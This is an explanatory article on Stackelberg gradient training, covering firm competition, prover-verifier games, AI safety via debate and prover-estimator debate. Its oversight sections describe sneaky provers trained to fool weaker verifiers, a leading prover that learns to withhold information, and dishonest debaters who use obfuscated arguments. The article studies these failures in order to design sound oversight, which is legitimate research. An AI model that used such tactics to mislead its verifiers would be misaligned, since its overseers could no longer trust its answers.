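# Stackelberg gradient training: leaders that differentiate through a follower's response, and its use for debaters, provers and verifiers

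## What are leaders and followers when two models are trained against each other?

Stackelberg gradient training methods train two machine-learning models whose objectives depend on each other. One model, the leader, commits to its parameters first, and the other, the follower, adapts to them. The leader's training update includes both the immediate effect of changing its parameters on its own objective and an estimate of how the follower will change in response. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. Researchers have since applied the idea to image generators, reinforcement learning and, more tentatively, oversight games, in which a weaker model or a person has to get honest help from a stronger model that may be untrustworthy.

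### Two models, two losses

Here, a model is a list of adjustable numbers (its parameters) together with a loss, a number that measures how badly the model performs. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Two models play a game when each model's loss also depends on the other's parameters. The first player has parameters x and loss f₁(x, y), and the second has parameters y and loss f₂(x, y). Each player controls only its own parameters. The game is zero-sum if f₂ = −f₁, so that whatever one player gains, the other loses. It is general-sum if the losses can be any pair, including losses that partly align.

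The best-known case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) recount in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the original GAN was zero-sum, but its inventors recommended a different generator loss in practice because it gives stronger gradients early in training. The new loss makes the game general-sum, although the goal is the same.

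There are two common ways to run gradient descent on such a pair. With simultaneous updates, both players compute their steps from the current parameters and move together. With alternating updates, one player moves first and the other computes its step from the updated parameters. Neither method is guaranteed to converge. The standard illustration is a game in which each player controls one number, and the first player tries to minimise their product while the second tries to maximise it. The only resting point is where both numbers are zero. Each player's best direction depends on the sign of the other's number, so when one player gains the advantage, the other moves to reverse it, and the pair circle the resting point. Gidel and colleagues prove that simultaneous updates spiral outward in this game, while alternating updates stay within bounds but never reach the resting point. In a calculation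 from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), both numbers start at 0.5, and fifty simultaneous steps of size 0.1 move the pair from 0.707 to 0.907 away from the resting point.

Practitioners mostly train GANs by alternating the two models' updates, as *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) observes. Alternating helps, but it does not guarantee convergence. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that in unconstrained zero-sum games, alternating play stays at roughly the same distance from the equilibrium, and so keeps returning close to where it began. The average over a whole run does better. For a class of constrained zero-sum games, Nan and Iyengar prove in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear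 Games* (2025) that the error of this average shrinks as 1/T over T steps, whereas simultaneous updates appear limited to 1/√T.

A Stackelberg leader computes its step by accounting for how the other player's parameters will change in response to that step. In an alternating scheme, each player computes its step with the other's current parameters held fixed, so taking turns does not make either player a leader.

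### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose the leader has committed to x. The follower's best response, written r(x), is the value of y that makes f₂(x, y) as small as possible. (Several values may tie for the minimum, a complication that turns out to matter.)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x\*, y\*) in which each player best-responds to the other:

f₁(x\*, y\*) ≤ f₁(x, y\*) for every x, and f₂(x\*, y\*) ≤ f₂(x\*, y) for every y.

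Neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair in which the follower best-responds, so that y\* = r(x\*), and the leader has chosen optimally in view of that response:

f₁(x\*, r(x\*)) ≤ f₁(x, r(x)) for every x.

Both definitions require the same thing of the follower. For the leader, the Nash condition compares values of x with y fixed at y\*, whereas the Stackelberg condition lets y change in response to x. Because neural network losses typically have many local minima, researchers usually work with local versions of both equilibria, in which the inequalities need to hold only for nearby parameters.

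### Two firms and one market

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, test their training method on the kind of market that Stackelberg studied. Two firms make the same good. Firm 1 produces q₁ units at a cost of 5 each, firm 2 produces q₂ units at a cost of 2 each, and the market price is 100 − q₁ − q₂. Firms maximise profit, which amounts to minimising a loss equal to minus the profit. The profits are

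π₁ = (95 − q₁ − q₂) q₁ and π₂ = (98 − q₁ − q₂) q₂.

Setting the derivative of π₂ with respect to q₂ to zero gives firm 2's best response, r(q₁) = (98 − q₁)/2. Firm 2 makes half a unit less for every extra unit that firm 1 makes. The same step for firm 1 gives its best response, (95 − q₂)/2.

If the firms choose at the same time, both equations have to hold, and their only solution is the Nash equilibrium, q₁ = 30.67 and q₂ = 33.67. If firm 1 commits first, it can substitute firm 2's response into its own profit, which becomes (46 − q₁/2) q₁. This profit is highest at q₁ = 46, and firm 2 responds with q₂ = 26.

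| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 30.67 | 33.67 | 35.67 | 940 | 1133 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, firm 1 leading | 46 | 26 | 28 | 1058 | 676 |

These profits are calculated directly from the formulas. Fiez and colleagues report slightly different ones (944.4 and 1114.7 at the Nash equilibrium, 1048.2 and 659.9 at the Stackelberg equilibrium), probably because their simulation added random noise to every update.

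At the Nash equilibrium, firm 1 gains nothing by producing another unit if firm 2's output stays fixed. But firm 2 would respond by cutting its output by half a unit, which would limit the fall in price, so firm 1 would profit from the extra unit. A leader's gradient includes a term for the effect of this response, which an ordinary gradient omits.

The example also shows why a leader must be committed to its choice. Once firm 2 has settled on 26 units, firm 1 could raise its profit to about 1190 by dropping to 34.5 units. If firm 2 had expected this, it would never have cut back to 26. The Stackelberg pair is therefore not a Nash equilibrium here, and it is stable only because firm 1's output is final and firm 2 can see it. Garrido-Merchán says that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. When the players are models, the designer can meet both conditions by freezing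 the leader's weights while the follower trains against them.

### What leading is worth

Firm 1's gain is an instance of a general result that Fiez and colleagues restate from earlier game theory. If the follower has exactly one best response to each action the leader might take, the leader does at least as well at a Stackelberg equilibrium as at any Nash equilibrium. This is because the leader could commit to its own half of the Nash equilibrium that is best for it. The follower's only best response would be the other half, so the leader would get its Nash outcome. It would choose a different commitment only if that gave it a better outcome.

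The result does not guarantee the follower's payoff. Firm 2 loses about 40 per cent of its profit when firm 1 leads. But the follower does not always lose. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector who commits in advance to a randomised strategy earns more than at the Nash equilibrium, while the other party earns the same as at that equilibrium.

The guarantee can fail when the follower is indifferent between replies. Garrido-Merchán gives a small game whose only Nash equilibrium gives the leader a payoff of 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing between its two actions with a fair coin, the follower does equally well with either of its two replies. The leader then gets 3.5 if the follower picks the reply that suits the leader, but only 1.5 if it picks the other. In this game, the leader can easily break the tie in its favour by weighting the coin very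 slightly towards its second action, which barely lowers its payoff. But a small error in the other direction would drop the payoff from about 3.5 to about 1.5, which makes the best commitment difficult for a numerical optimiser to handle.

A leader that cannot randomise may also lose its advantage. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and earn 0 on average. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) points out that a leader who must commit to a definite side earns −1, because the follower plays whatever beats it. This is consistent with the general result, since this leader cannot choose the random strategy. The common statement that the order of moves doesn't matter in zero-sum games therefore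 holds for matching pennies only when both players can randomise. The order can matter for a designer who makes a deterministic model the leader against an adversary, because that model cannot randomise either.

### Provers, verifiers, debaters and judges

In a prover-verifier game, a strong, untrusted model argues for an answer and a weaker, trusted model decides whether to accept it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the version for neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The verifier must answer a yes-or-no question, and its loss is low if it answers correctly. The prover sees the same question and sends the verifier a message, and its loss is low if the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their objectives agree when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no", so the game is general-sum.

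In one of their toy tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of a spot and the verifier inspects it. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. The hope is to use such games in situations more like the running example in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), where a powerful system writes code that is hard to follow and a weaker system, which could not have written it, has to decide whether it meets the specification. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built such a game with language models and grade-school mathematics problems. Their prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the helpful role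 and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky role.

A good verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if, whenever the true answer is "yes", some prover can convince it of that. It is sound if no prover can convince it of a "yes" when the true answer is "no". A verifier can trivially be complete by accepting everything, or sound by rejecting everything. Hammond and Adam-Day allow for errors: the verifier must accept true claims with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it faces the intended prover, and reject false ones with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever prover it faces. They require ε_c + ε_s < 1, which rules out a verifier that ignores the evidence and tosses a coin, since its error rates add up to 1.

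Soundness is much harder to establish, because it covers every possible prover, including ones nobody has trained. In game terms, it is a claim about the follower's best response, because if the prover best at fooling a given verifier cannot fool it, no prover can. An experiment can test only the provers it includes, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for weaker requirements. The helpful prover must usually be right, and the verifier must usually accept its correct solutions. The verifier must also rarely accept wrong solutions from adversaries of the same model family after a limited amount of optimisation.

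Debate replaces the single prover with two that oppose each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and declares a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Asked where to go on holiday, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point it can settle, rather than consider everything about every destination. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter. They offered modest evidence from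 an experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels revealed, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

When the judge in a debate leads, both debaters are followers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out how a fixed judge defines a zero-sum game between the debaters for each question, so the natural counterpart of a single follower's best response is a Nash equilibrium between them. Hammond and Adam-Day define Stackelberg equilibria with several followers in this way, and assume that the leader gets the worst such equilibrium if there is more than one.

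### The order of commitment

The training schedule chosen by the designer, rather than the losses, determines whether a prover or a verifier moves first. If the designer freezes the verifier, trains the prover against it until the prover stops improving, and then updates the verifier with a gradient that accounts for the prover's reaction, the verifier is the leader. Swapping the roles makes the prover the leader, and updating both at the same pace comes closer to the simultaneous game. Because these arrangements have different solutions, Garrido-Merchán treats the relative speed of the two training loops as a modelling decision rather than an implementation detail. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) describes an intermediate game in which the leader first publicly restricts itself to a subset of its actions, and then both players choose at once. The simultaneous and Stackelberg outcomes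 are special cases of this game.

The choice of leader affects oversight. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) separates the parts of a debate that designers can change from those they generally cannot, and the order of commitment fits naturally in the first group. Anil and colleagues list eight versions of the prover-verifier game, which differ in who commits first and whether the players see the particular question before or after they commit. In five of the eight, a complete and sound verifier need not be an equilibrium.

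## Which player should lead in an oversight game?

Training a prover and a verifier to equilibrium guarantees a trustworthy verifier only in some versions of the prover-verifier game. Anil and colleagues worked out which of their eight versions provide this guarantee.

### Eight orders of play

For a given question and message, let v be the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". The verifier's loss is −log v if the correct answer is "yes" and −log(1 − v) if it is "no". The prover's loss is −log v in both cases. Both players minimise their average loss over many questions. The logarithm penalises the prover heavily when the verifier is nearly certain of "no". Raising v from one half to 1 lowers the prover's loss by 0.69, but lowering v towards 0 raises it without limit.

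The eight versions are the possible orders in which the players choose their strategies (in practice, their network weights) and the question arrives with its correct answer. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has at least one perfectly complete and sound rule, that it may randomise among its rules, and that both players can ignore the question. The table's last column concerns a toy task described below.

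| Order of events | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong | Does gradient descent find a good protocol on the toy task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Shown locally |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Shown locally |
| Both together, question | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover | Yes |
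| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | The prover reveals nothing | No |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | The verifier does not need the prover | No |
| Question, both together | No | No | The verifier does not need the prover | No |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier does not need the prover | No |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier does not need the prover | No |

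In the last four rows, the verifier knows the question and its answer before it picks a strategy. It can adopt "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, and get zero loss without checking anything. The designer therefore can't infer from an equilibrium whether the verifier can check a proof.

When the prover leads and the question comes last, the prover has an incentive to send uninformative messages. Suppose half of all questions have the answer "yes". Once the prover has committed, the verifier's best response to each message is to report v, the probability that the answer is "yes" given that message. These probabilities average one half whatever the prover does, so the prover can only decide how widely they spread. Because its loss, −log v, is convex, any spread raises its average loss, and its best policy is to send messages that carry no information.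 In the small example that Anil and colleagues use for their proof, an honest prover suffers an infinite loss, since the verifier learns to reject every false claim with certainty. A prover that always sends the same meaningless message loses only log 2. They call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of publishing so much that nobody can tell what is true. The failure depends on the shape of the loss. If the prover's loss were 1 − v, it would lose the same amount on average whether it revealed everything or nothing.

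These problems disappear if the verifier leads and must commit to a rule before it sees the question. If the rule is complete and sound, the prover's best response is to give correct proofs wherever they exist, because nothing else gets a "yes", and the verifier's loss is zero. An incomplete or unsound rule has a positive loss on some question, so it can't be optimal for the leader. A rule is therefore an equilibrium choice for the verifier if and only if it is complete and sound.

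A perfectly sound verifier gives "yes" a probability of exactly 0 whenever the answer is "no", so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever the prover does. Strictly speaking, the prover then has no reason to send good proofs even for true claims. The argument holds if the prover minimises its loss one question at a time, or if something keeps the verifier's probabilities slightly above 0.

If both players choose their strategies simultaneously before the question arrives, a complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends uninformative messages and the verifier ignores them. The prover gains nothing by sending informative messages if the verifier ignores them, and the verifier is right to ignore messages that are uninformative. Neither player can escape this equilibrium by changing its strategy alone. A verifier that leads can escape it, because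 it commits to using the messages and the prover adapts.

It follows that every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game is also a Nash equilibrium, since a verifier whose loss is already zero cannot gain by changing its strategy. In the market example, the leading firm could have gained by cutting its output once its rival's output was fixed. The designer of the oversight game therefore needs commitment to steer the players towards the good protocol, but not to keep them there.

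### What the prover's gradient does

Anil and colleagues also studied whether gradient descent finds these equilibria, using a task small enough to solve by hand. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one token. The verifier sees only the token and has to guess the bit. The prover is trained to make the verifier guess 1, whatever the bit is. It cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1, so either token proves the bit's value. It can send any other token regardless of the bit, so those tokens prove nothing. A channel like this is called a binary erasure channel because a message either arrives intact or is erased. In the ideal protocol, the prover sends token 1 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier guesses 1 only when it receives that token.

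Their Theorem 4 is that ordinary gradient descent by both players converges to the ideal protocol from any start in which the prover gives every permitted token some probability. The proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that an entropy penalty of strength λ keeps the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1.

Let a be the probability that the prover sends token 1 when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends token 0 when the bit is 0. All the uninformative tokens behave alike, so one token, 2, can stand for them. A fast verifier settles on these probabilities of guessing 1 after tokens 1, 0 and 2:

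v₁ = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ)

v₀ = λ/(1 + 2λ)

v₂ = D/((2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ)), where D = 1 − a + λ(2 − a − b).

Only v₂ depends on the prover's behaviour. Up to a constant factor, the prover's loss is

L = −a log v₁ − b log v₀ − (2 − a − b) log v₂.

An ordinary gradient step treats the three v's as fixed. The derivative of L with respect to a is then log(v₂/v₁), which is negative because the verifier scores token 1 higher than token 2. Gradient descent therefore raises a until the prover always sends the proof when it has one. The derivative with respect to b is log(v₂/v₀), which is positive, so gradient descent lowers b and the prover stops reporting that the bit is 0.

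In Theorem 5, the prover leads. The prover substitutes the formula for v₂ into its loss before differentiating, so its gradient accounts for the verifier's reaction. This adds (1 − b)/D to the derivative with respect to a and −(1 − a)/D to the derivative with respect to b. Both derivatives are now positive, so the prover lowers a and b together until it sends only uninformative tokens.

A numerical example shows the reversal. With a = b = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the verifier guesses 1 with probability 0.917 after token 1, 0.5 after token 2 and 0.083 after token 0. The ordinary derivative with respect to a is −0.606, and the response correction of +0.833 brings the total to +0.227. Sending token 1 more often wins the prover more acceptances now, but token 2 then comes increasingly from cases where the bit is 0, and the verifier will learn to distrust it. The prover loses more from that distrust than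 it gains from the extra proofs.

The verifier responds almost instantly in both theorems, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the correction. Letting one model learn faster is therefore not enough to make the slower model a Stackelberg leader. This helps the designer here, because a more accurate gradient for the prover breaks the protocol.

The result that matters most for oversight, that gradient descent converges when the verifier leads, has the least support. A table in the paper lists it with a note that convergence was shown only locally, meaning from a start already near the equilibrium. The paper gives no separate theorem or proof for it.

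### Verifiers that make mistakes

The match between verifier-leading equilibria and good protocols depends on there being a perfect deterministic rule. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this assumption severely restricts the game. If a verifier may never accept a false claim, interaction can only establish claims in the class NP, which have a short written proof that a computer can check quickly. A verifier that can ask random questions over several rounds and tolerate a small chance of error can handle the class PSPACE, which includes every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

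They prove in Proposition 7 that, once the verifier may err, a protocol need not be a verifier-leading equilibrium to be valid, meaning ε_c + ε_s < 1, and that being such an equilibrium does not guarantee validity. The proof uses four claims, numbered 0 to 3, and the odd-numbered ones are true. The prover's message is also a number from 0 to 3, and the verifier randomises among three rules. Rule A accepts messages 1 and 2, rule B accepts messages 0 and 1, and rule C accepts everything.

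Suppose the verifier uses rule A with probability 5/8 and rule B with probability 3/8, and the prover sends 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. The verifier accepts every true claim. No prover strategy can get a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, so the errors add up to 5/8 and the protocol is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover can raise the chance that claim 2 is accepted from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0. A prover that best-responds will look for the errors that a valid protocol allows.

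Hammond and Adam-Day use the same example to show that an equilibrium can be invalid if claim 3 is common enough. This half of the proof does not work with the strategies as the paper defines them. They assume that the prover can get claim 3 accepted only by sending message 3. But in two of its three strategies the prover sends message 1 for that claim, and all of the verifier's rules accept message 1. The verifier's best commitment is then an even mixture of rules A and B, which accepts every true claim and half of the false ones, and is valid.

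The concern behind the example is still reasonable. Validity is a condition on every claim, but the verifier in this game minimises its average loss, which can be low even if it fails badly on rare claims. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. In their protocol, the players exchange messages over several rounds. The verifier's loss is ε_c + ε_s and the prover's is ε_c − ε_s, where ε_c is now the verifier's error on the true claim it handles worst, and ε_s is its error on the false claim it handles worst. They prove (Theorem 8) that a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game.

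The theorem uses "approximate" loosely. The verifier's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest total error it can guarantee against a prover that approximately best-responds. If the best available verifier could guarantee a total error of 0.1, the tolerance would be 0.9, and a verifier with a total error of 0.95 would still count as playing an approximate equilibrium. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of the definition of validity in game terms. A designer can use it to choose which game to set up, but an approximate equilibrium in this sense may be only slightly better than tossing a coin. In classical interactive proofs, a verifier can reduce its error by repeating the procedure, but each repetition requires another run of the protocol.

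Worst-case losses are also hard to train on, because the worst claim may not be in the training data. One remedy in the paper is to add an adversary that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. The players then commit in the order verifier, prover, adversary, and the equilibria match those of the original game. One further theorem extends the result to two provers that agree on a joint strategy beforehand but cannot communicate while the verifier cross-examines them. Another extends it to a prover that must also avoid teaching the verifier anything beyond the answer. The verifier commits first in all of these games.

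### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues reach the same order of commitment with different incentives. Their verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The prover takes the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and its reward has to meet two conditions:

- A solution that fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) always earns more than a solution that does not, whatever the verifier's scores.
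- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more.

The verifier's loss is its average error in predicting correctness, with half the weight on helpful solutions and half on sneaky ones.

Under these conditions, a verifier, a helpful prover and a sneaky prover form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound. If they are, the helpful prover earns the highest possible reward. The verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of 0, but the sneaky prover still earns more by writing one than by writing a correct solution, so it has no reason to change. Conversely, the verifier's loss at such an equilibrium is zero. No incorrect solution can then have a positive score, because the sneaky prover would submit it and raise the loss.

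This avoids the problem of infinite losses, since the sneaky prover has a well-defined best response even when it cannot fool the verifier. However, the designer must know which solutions are correct to reward the prover. In the game of Anil and colleagues, only the verifier's loss depends on the correct answer.

The theorem also assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that the provers can carry out any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not meet the second assumption, because they sample their outputs and can represent only some mappings. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. The theorem does not limit what the verifier can compute, and an unlimited verifier could judge every solution correctly without a game. Anil and colleagues similarly assume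 that a perfect rule is available to the verifier. Oversight games are meant for verifiers that may not be able to check everything, and of these results, Hammond and Adam-Day's error-tolerant version comes closest to covering them.

### A debate in which the prover leads

In some oversight games, the prover leads instead of the verifier. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) analyses a zero-sum game between two AI systems in which the prover commits first. A human settles only the last and smallest point of dispute.

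The game is a response to obfuscated arguments. In an ordinary recursive debate, one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other has to point to a false one. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows a factor exists. But finding the interval that contains it would require factoring the number, which neither can do, so the honest debater loses.

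In the new protocol, the opponent (the estimator) gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, but does not have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and the next round breaks that claim down further. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities differ from its old one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction. The last round compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the prover cannot gain from that estimate.

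The prover commits first because of how the two halves of the proof work. An honest prover can safely do so because it can expect a positive payoff against any estimator, however powerful. For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to construct an estimator that counters a dishonest prover with only moderately more computation than the prover uses. They build it by running the prover repeatedly against itself, which is possible only once the prover is fixed.

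The leading prover in the game of Anil and colleagues reveals nothing because it is rewarded for a "yes" to every question, so informing the verifier can only hurt it. This prover does reveal information because its incentives are different. It chooses which answer to defend and receives a small reward if a random draw from the estimator's initial probability matches that answer. If the estimator stays close to the truth, the prover is most likely to get this reward by giving the correct answer.

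The guarantee requires that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim in its breakdown of the argument, and that the breakdown is stable. A breakdown is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to change the verdict, so ρ = 4. An argument whose conclusion depends on one uncertain link among many may have no stable breakdown, in which case the protocol will reject it even if it is correct.

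For a breakdown d levels deep, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that is right with probability P can expect at most P/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error. A prover that leads optimally must therefore have P close to 1. By Theorem 6.2, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, where the designer chooses ε.

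These conditions become strict quickly as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4, a depth of five and ε = 0.01, meeting them guarantees correct answers more than 95 per cent of the time. But 1/ρ^(d+1) is then 1/4096, so each player has to come within about 0.0000024 of its best payoff, in a game whose last-round stakes are of order 1. The prover can be unable to answer the smaller claims on no more than about one question in 410,000, and the breakdown can be unstable no more often than that. The bound on the estimator's size grows with the inverse square of the same small number. The proof shows only that these conditions are sufficient, so a real debate might do well without meeting them, but the theorem would not account for its success.

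The present form of the guarantee is also recent. It dates from July 2026, when a revised version of the preprint corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

### From equilibrium to training

Except for the toy channel result, none of these theorems shows that a training procedure reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks. Hammond and Adam-Day list finding a Stackelberg equilibrium and learning from worst cases as the two main obstacles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games".

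They add that a designer can use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded, since a prover that is often wrong cannot earn much. But that limit applies only when the estimator is close to its best response. A prover facing an undertrained estimator could earn a high payoff with wrong answers, so the designer first needs evidence that the estimator has little left to gain.

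In their experiments, Anil and colleagues trained towards a Nash equilibrium because they judged the gradient for a Stackelberg leader too difficult to compute. They then tested whether the verifier would also work as a leader by freezing it and giving the prover many more training steps (the first row of the table). They also optimised individual messages directly against the frozen verifier (the second row). If either attack makes the verifier accept false claims, the verifier is not sound, but surviving both does not prove that it is.

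## How does a leader differentiate through the follower's best response?

The gradient that Anil and colleagues judged too difficult to compute has a short formula, but the formula is hard to evaluate when the follower is a large network. Deriving it requires only the chain rule and the fact that the follower's gradient is zero at its best response.

### The derivation

Let the leader have m parameters, x, and the follower n parameters, y. If the follower plays its best response, the leader's loss is f₁(x, r(x)), which x affects both directly and by moving r(x). The chain rule gives the total derivative:

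response gradient = g_x + Jᵀ g_y

Here g_x is the leader's direct gradient, which treats the follower as fixed, and g_y is the gradient of the leader's loss with respect to the follower's parameters. J is the response Jacobian, the rate at which each follower parameter changes as each leader parameter changes. The term Jᵀ g_y is the response correction.

Nobody can write down r(x) for a neural network, but J can be found without it. At a best response, the follower's gradient is zero:

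∇_y f₂(x, r(x)) = 0

This is the follower's first-order condition, and it consists of n equations. Because it holds for every x, the left-hand side must stay at zero as x changes, so its derivative with respect to x is also zero:

B + H J = 0

The matrix B says how the follower's gradient changes when the leader moves and the follower stays still. H is the follower's Hessian, so H J says how the same gradient changes because the follower moves. The two effects must cancel. If H has an inverse, then

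J = −H⁻¹ B

and substituting this into the first formula gives

response gradient = g_x − Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_y.

| Symbol | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| g_x | m × 1 | Derivatives of the leader's loss in the leader's parameters |
| g_y | n × 1 | Derivatives of the leader's loss in the follower's parameters |
| H | n × n | Second derivatives of the follower's loss in the follower's parameters |
| B | n × m | Derivatives of the follower's gradient in the leader's parameters |
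| J | n × m | Derivatives of the follower's best response in the leader's parameters |

In the market example, H is 2 and B is 1, so J is −1/2, which matches firm 2's cut of half a unit. At the Nash equilibrium, firm 1's direct gradient is zero, but its response gradient is −15.33.

The implicit function theorem justifies the step from the first-order condition to J. If H is invertible at a point where the follower's gradient is zero, then exactly one smooth response function passes through that point locally, and its derivative there is −H⁻¹B. Because this result is local, the formula doesn't account for a follower with several minima, which might jump from one to another when the leader moves. The formula also applies at points that aren't minima. If H has a negative eigenvalue, J describes how a saddle point or a maximum moves, and a follower running gradient descent would not stay there.

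The formula holds only when the follower is at its best response. *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2020) evaluates it at the current parameters anyway. In each round of the paper's algorithm, the leader takes one step along the response gradient while the follower takes one ordinary gradient step with a larger learning rate.

The leader can compute its gradient by solving H w = g_y for a single vector w of length n and then evaluating g_x − Bᵀw. This avoids forming J, which would have a trillion entries for two networks of a million parameters each.

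### The verifier's update

In a prover-verifier game where the verifier leads, let the verifier have parameters θ_v and loss L_v, and let the prover have parameters θ_p and loss L_p. With learning rates α_v and α_p, the updates are

θ_v ← θ_v − α_v [ ∇_v L_v − (∇²_pv L_p)ᵀ (∇²_pp L_p)⁻¹ ∇_p L_v ]

θ_p ← θ_p − α_p ∇_p L_p

The matrix ∇²_pv L_p corresponds to B, and ∇²_pp L_p corresponds to H. Computing the verifier's gradient requires second derivatives of the prover's loss, but only first derivatives of the verifier's own loss.

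Hammond and Adam-Day give an update of this kind, but their printed formula is missing its square brackets. As a result, it subtracts the last term instead of adding it and doesn't scale that term by the learning rate. The error probably did not affect their experiments, since they say their training omitted some of the more advanced methods in the paper.

### How the correction removes rotation

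Consider a zero-sum game in which each player controls one number. The leader chooses x to minimise

f = xy − (η/2) y²

and the follower chooses y to maximise it. This is the product game from the first section with a penalty that stops the follower from making y very large. The follower's best response is r(x) = x/η. Let η = 0.5, so that r(x) = 2x.

With ordinary simultaneous gradients and very small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x − 0.5y. The eigenvalues of this system are −0.25 ± 0.97i. The negative real part means that the players approach the resting point at zero, and the imaginary part means that they rotate around it, so they spiral inward. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, x overshoots zero and reaches −0.44 before it turns back.

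For the response gradient, the follower minimises −f, so H = η and B = −1. The leader's direct gradient is y, and g_y is x − ηy. The formula gives

y + (x − ηy)/η = x/η

The terms in y cancel, so the leader now moves towards zero at the rate 2x, whatever the follower does. The eigenvalues are −2 and −0.5. Both are real, so the rotation is gone. From the same starting point, x shrinks steadily to zero, while y rises to about 0.32 and then falls.

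The same cancellation occurs at any point where both gradients are zero in a zero-sum game with an invertible H. A small movement by the follower then has no first-order effect on the leader's response gradient. The follower still reacts to the leader, but the feedback loop that causes rotation is broken. Fiez and colleagues use this to show that the eigenvalues at such a point are real, because they are the eigenvalues of two symmetric matrices, the follower's Hessian and the second derivative of f₁(x, r(x)). In general-sum games the cancellation usually fails, and some rotation can remain.

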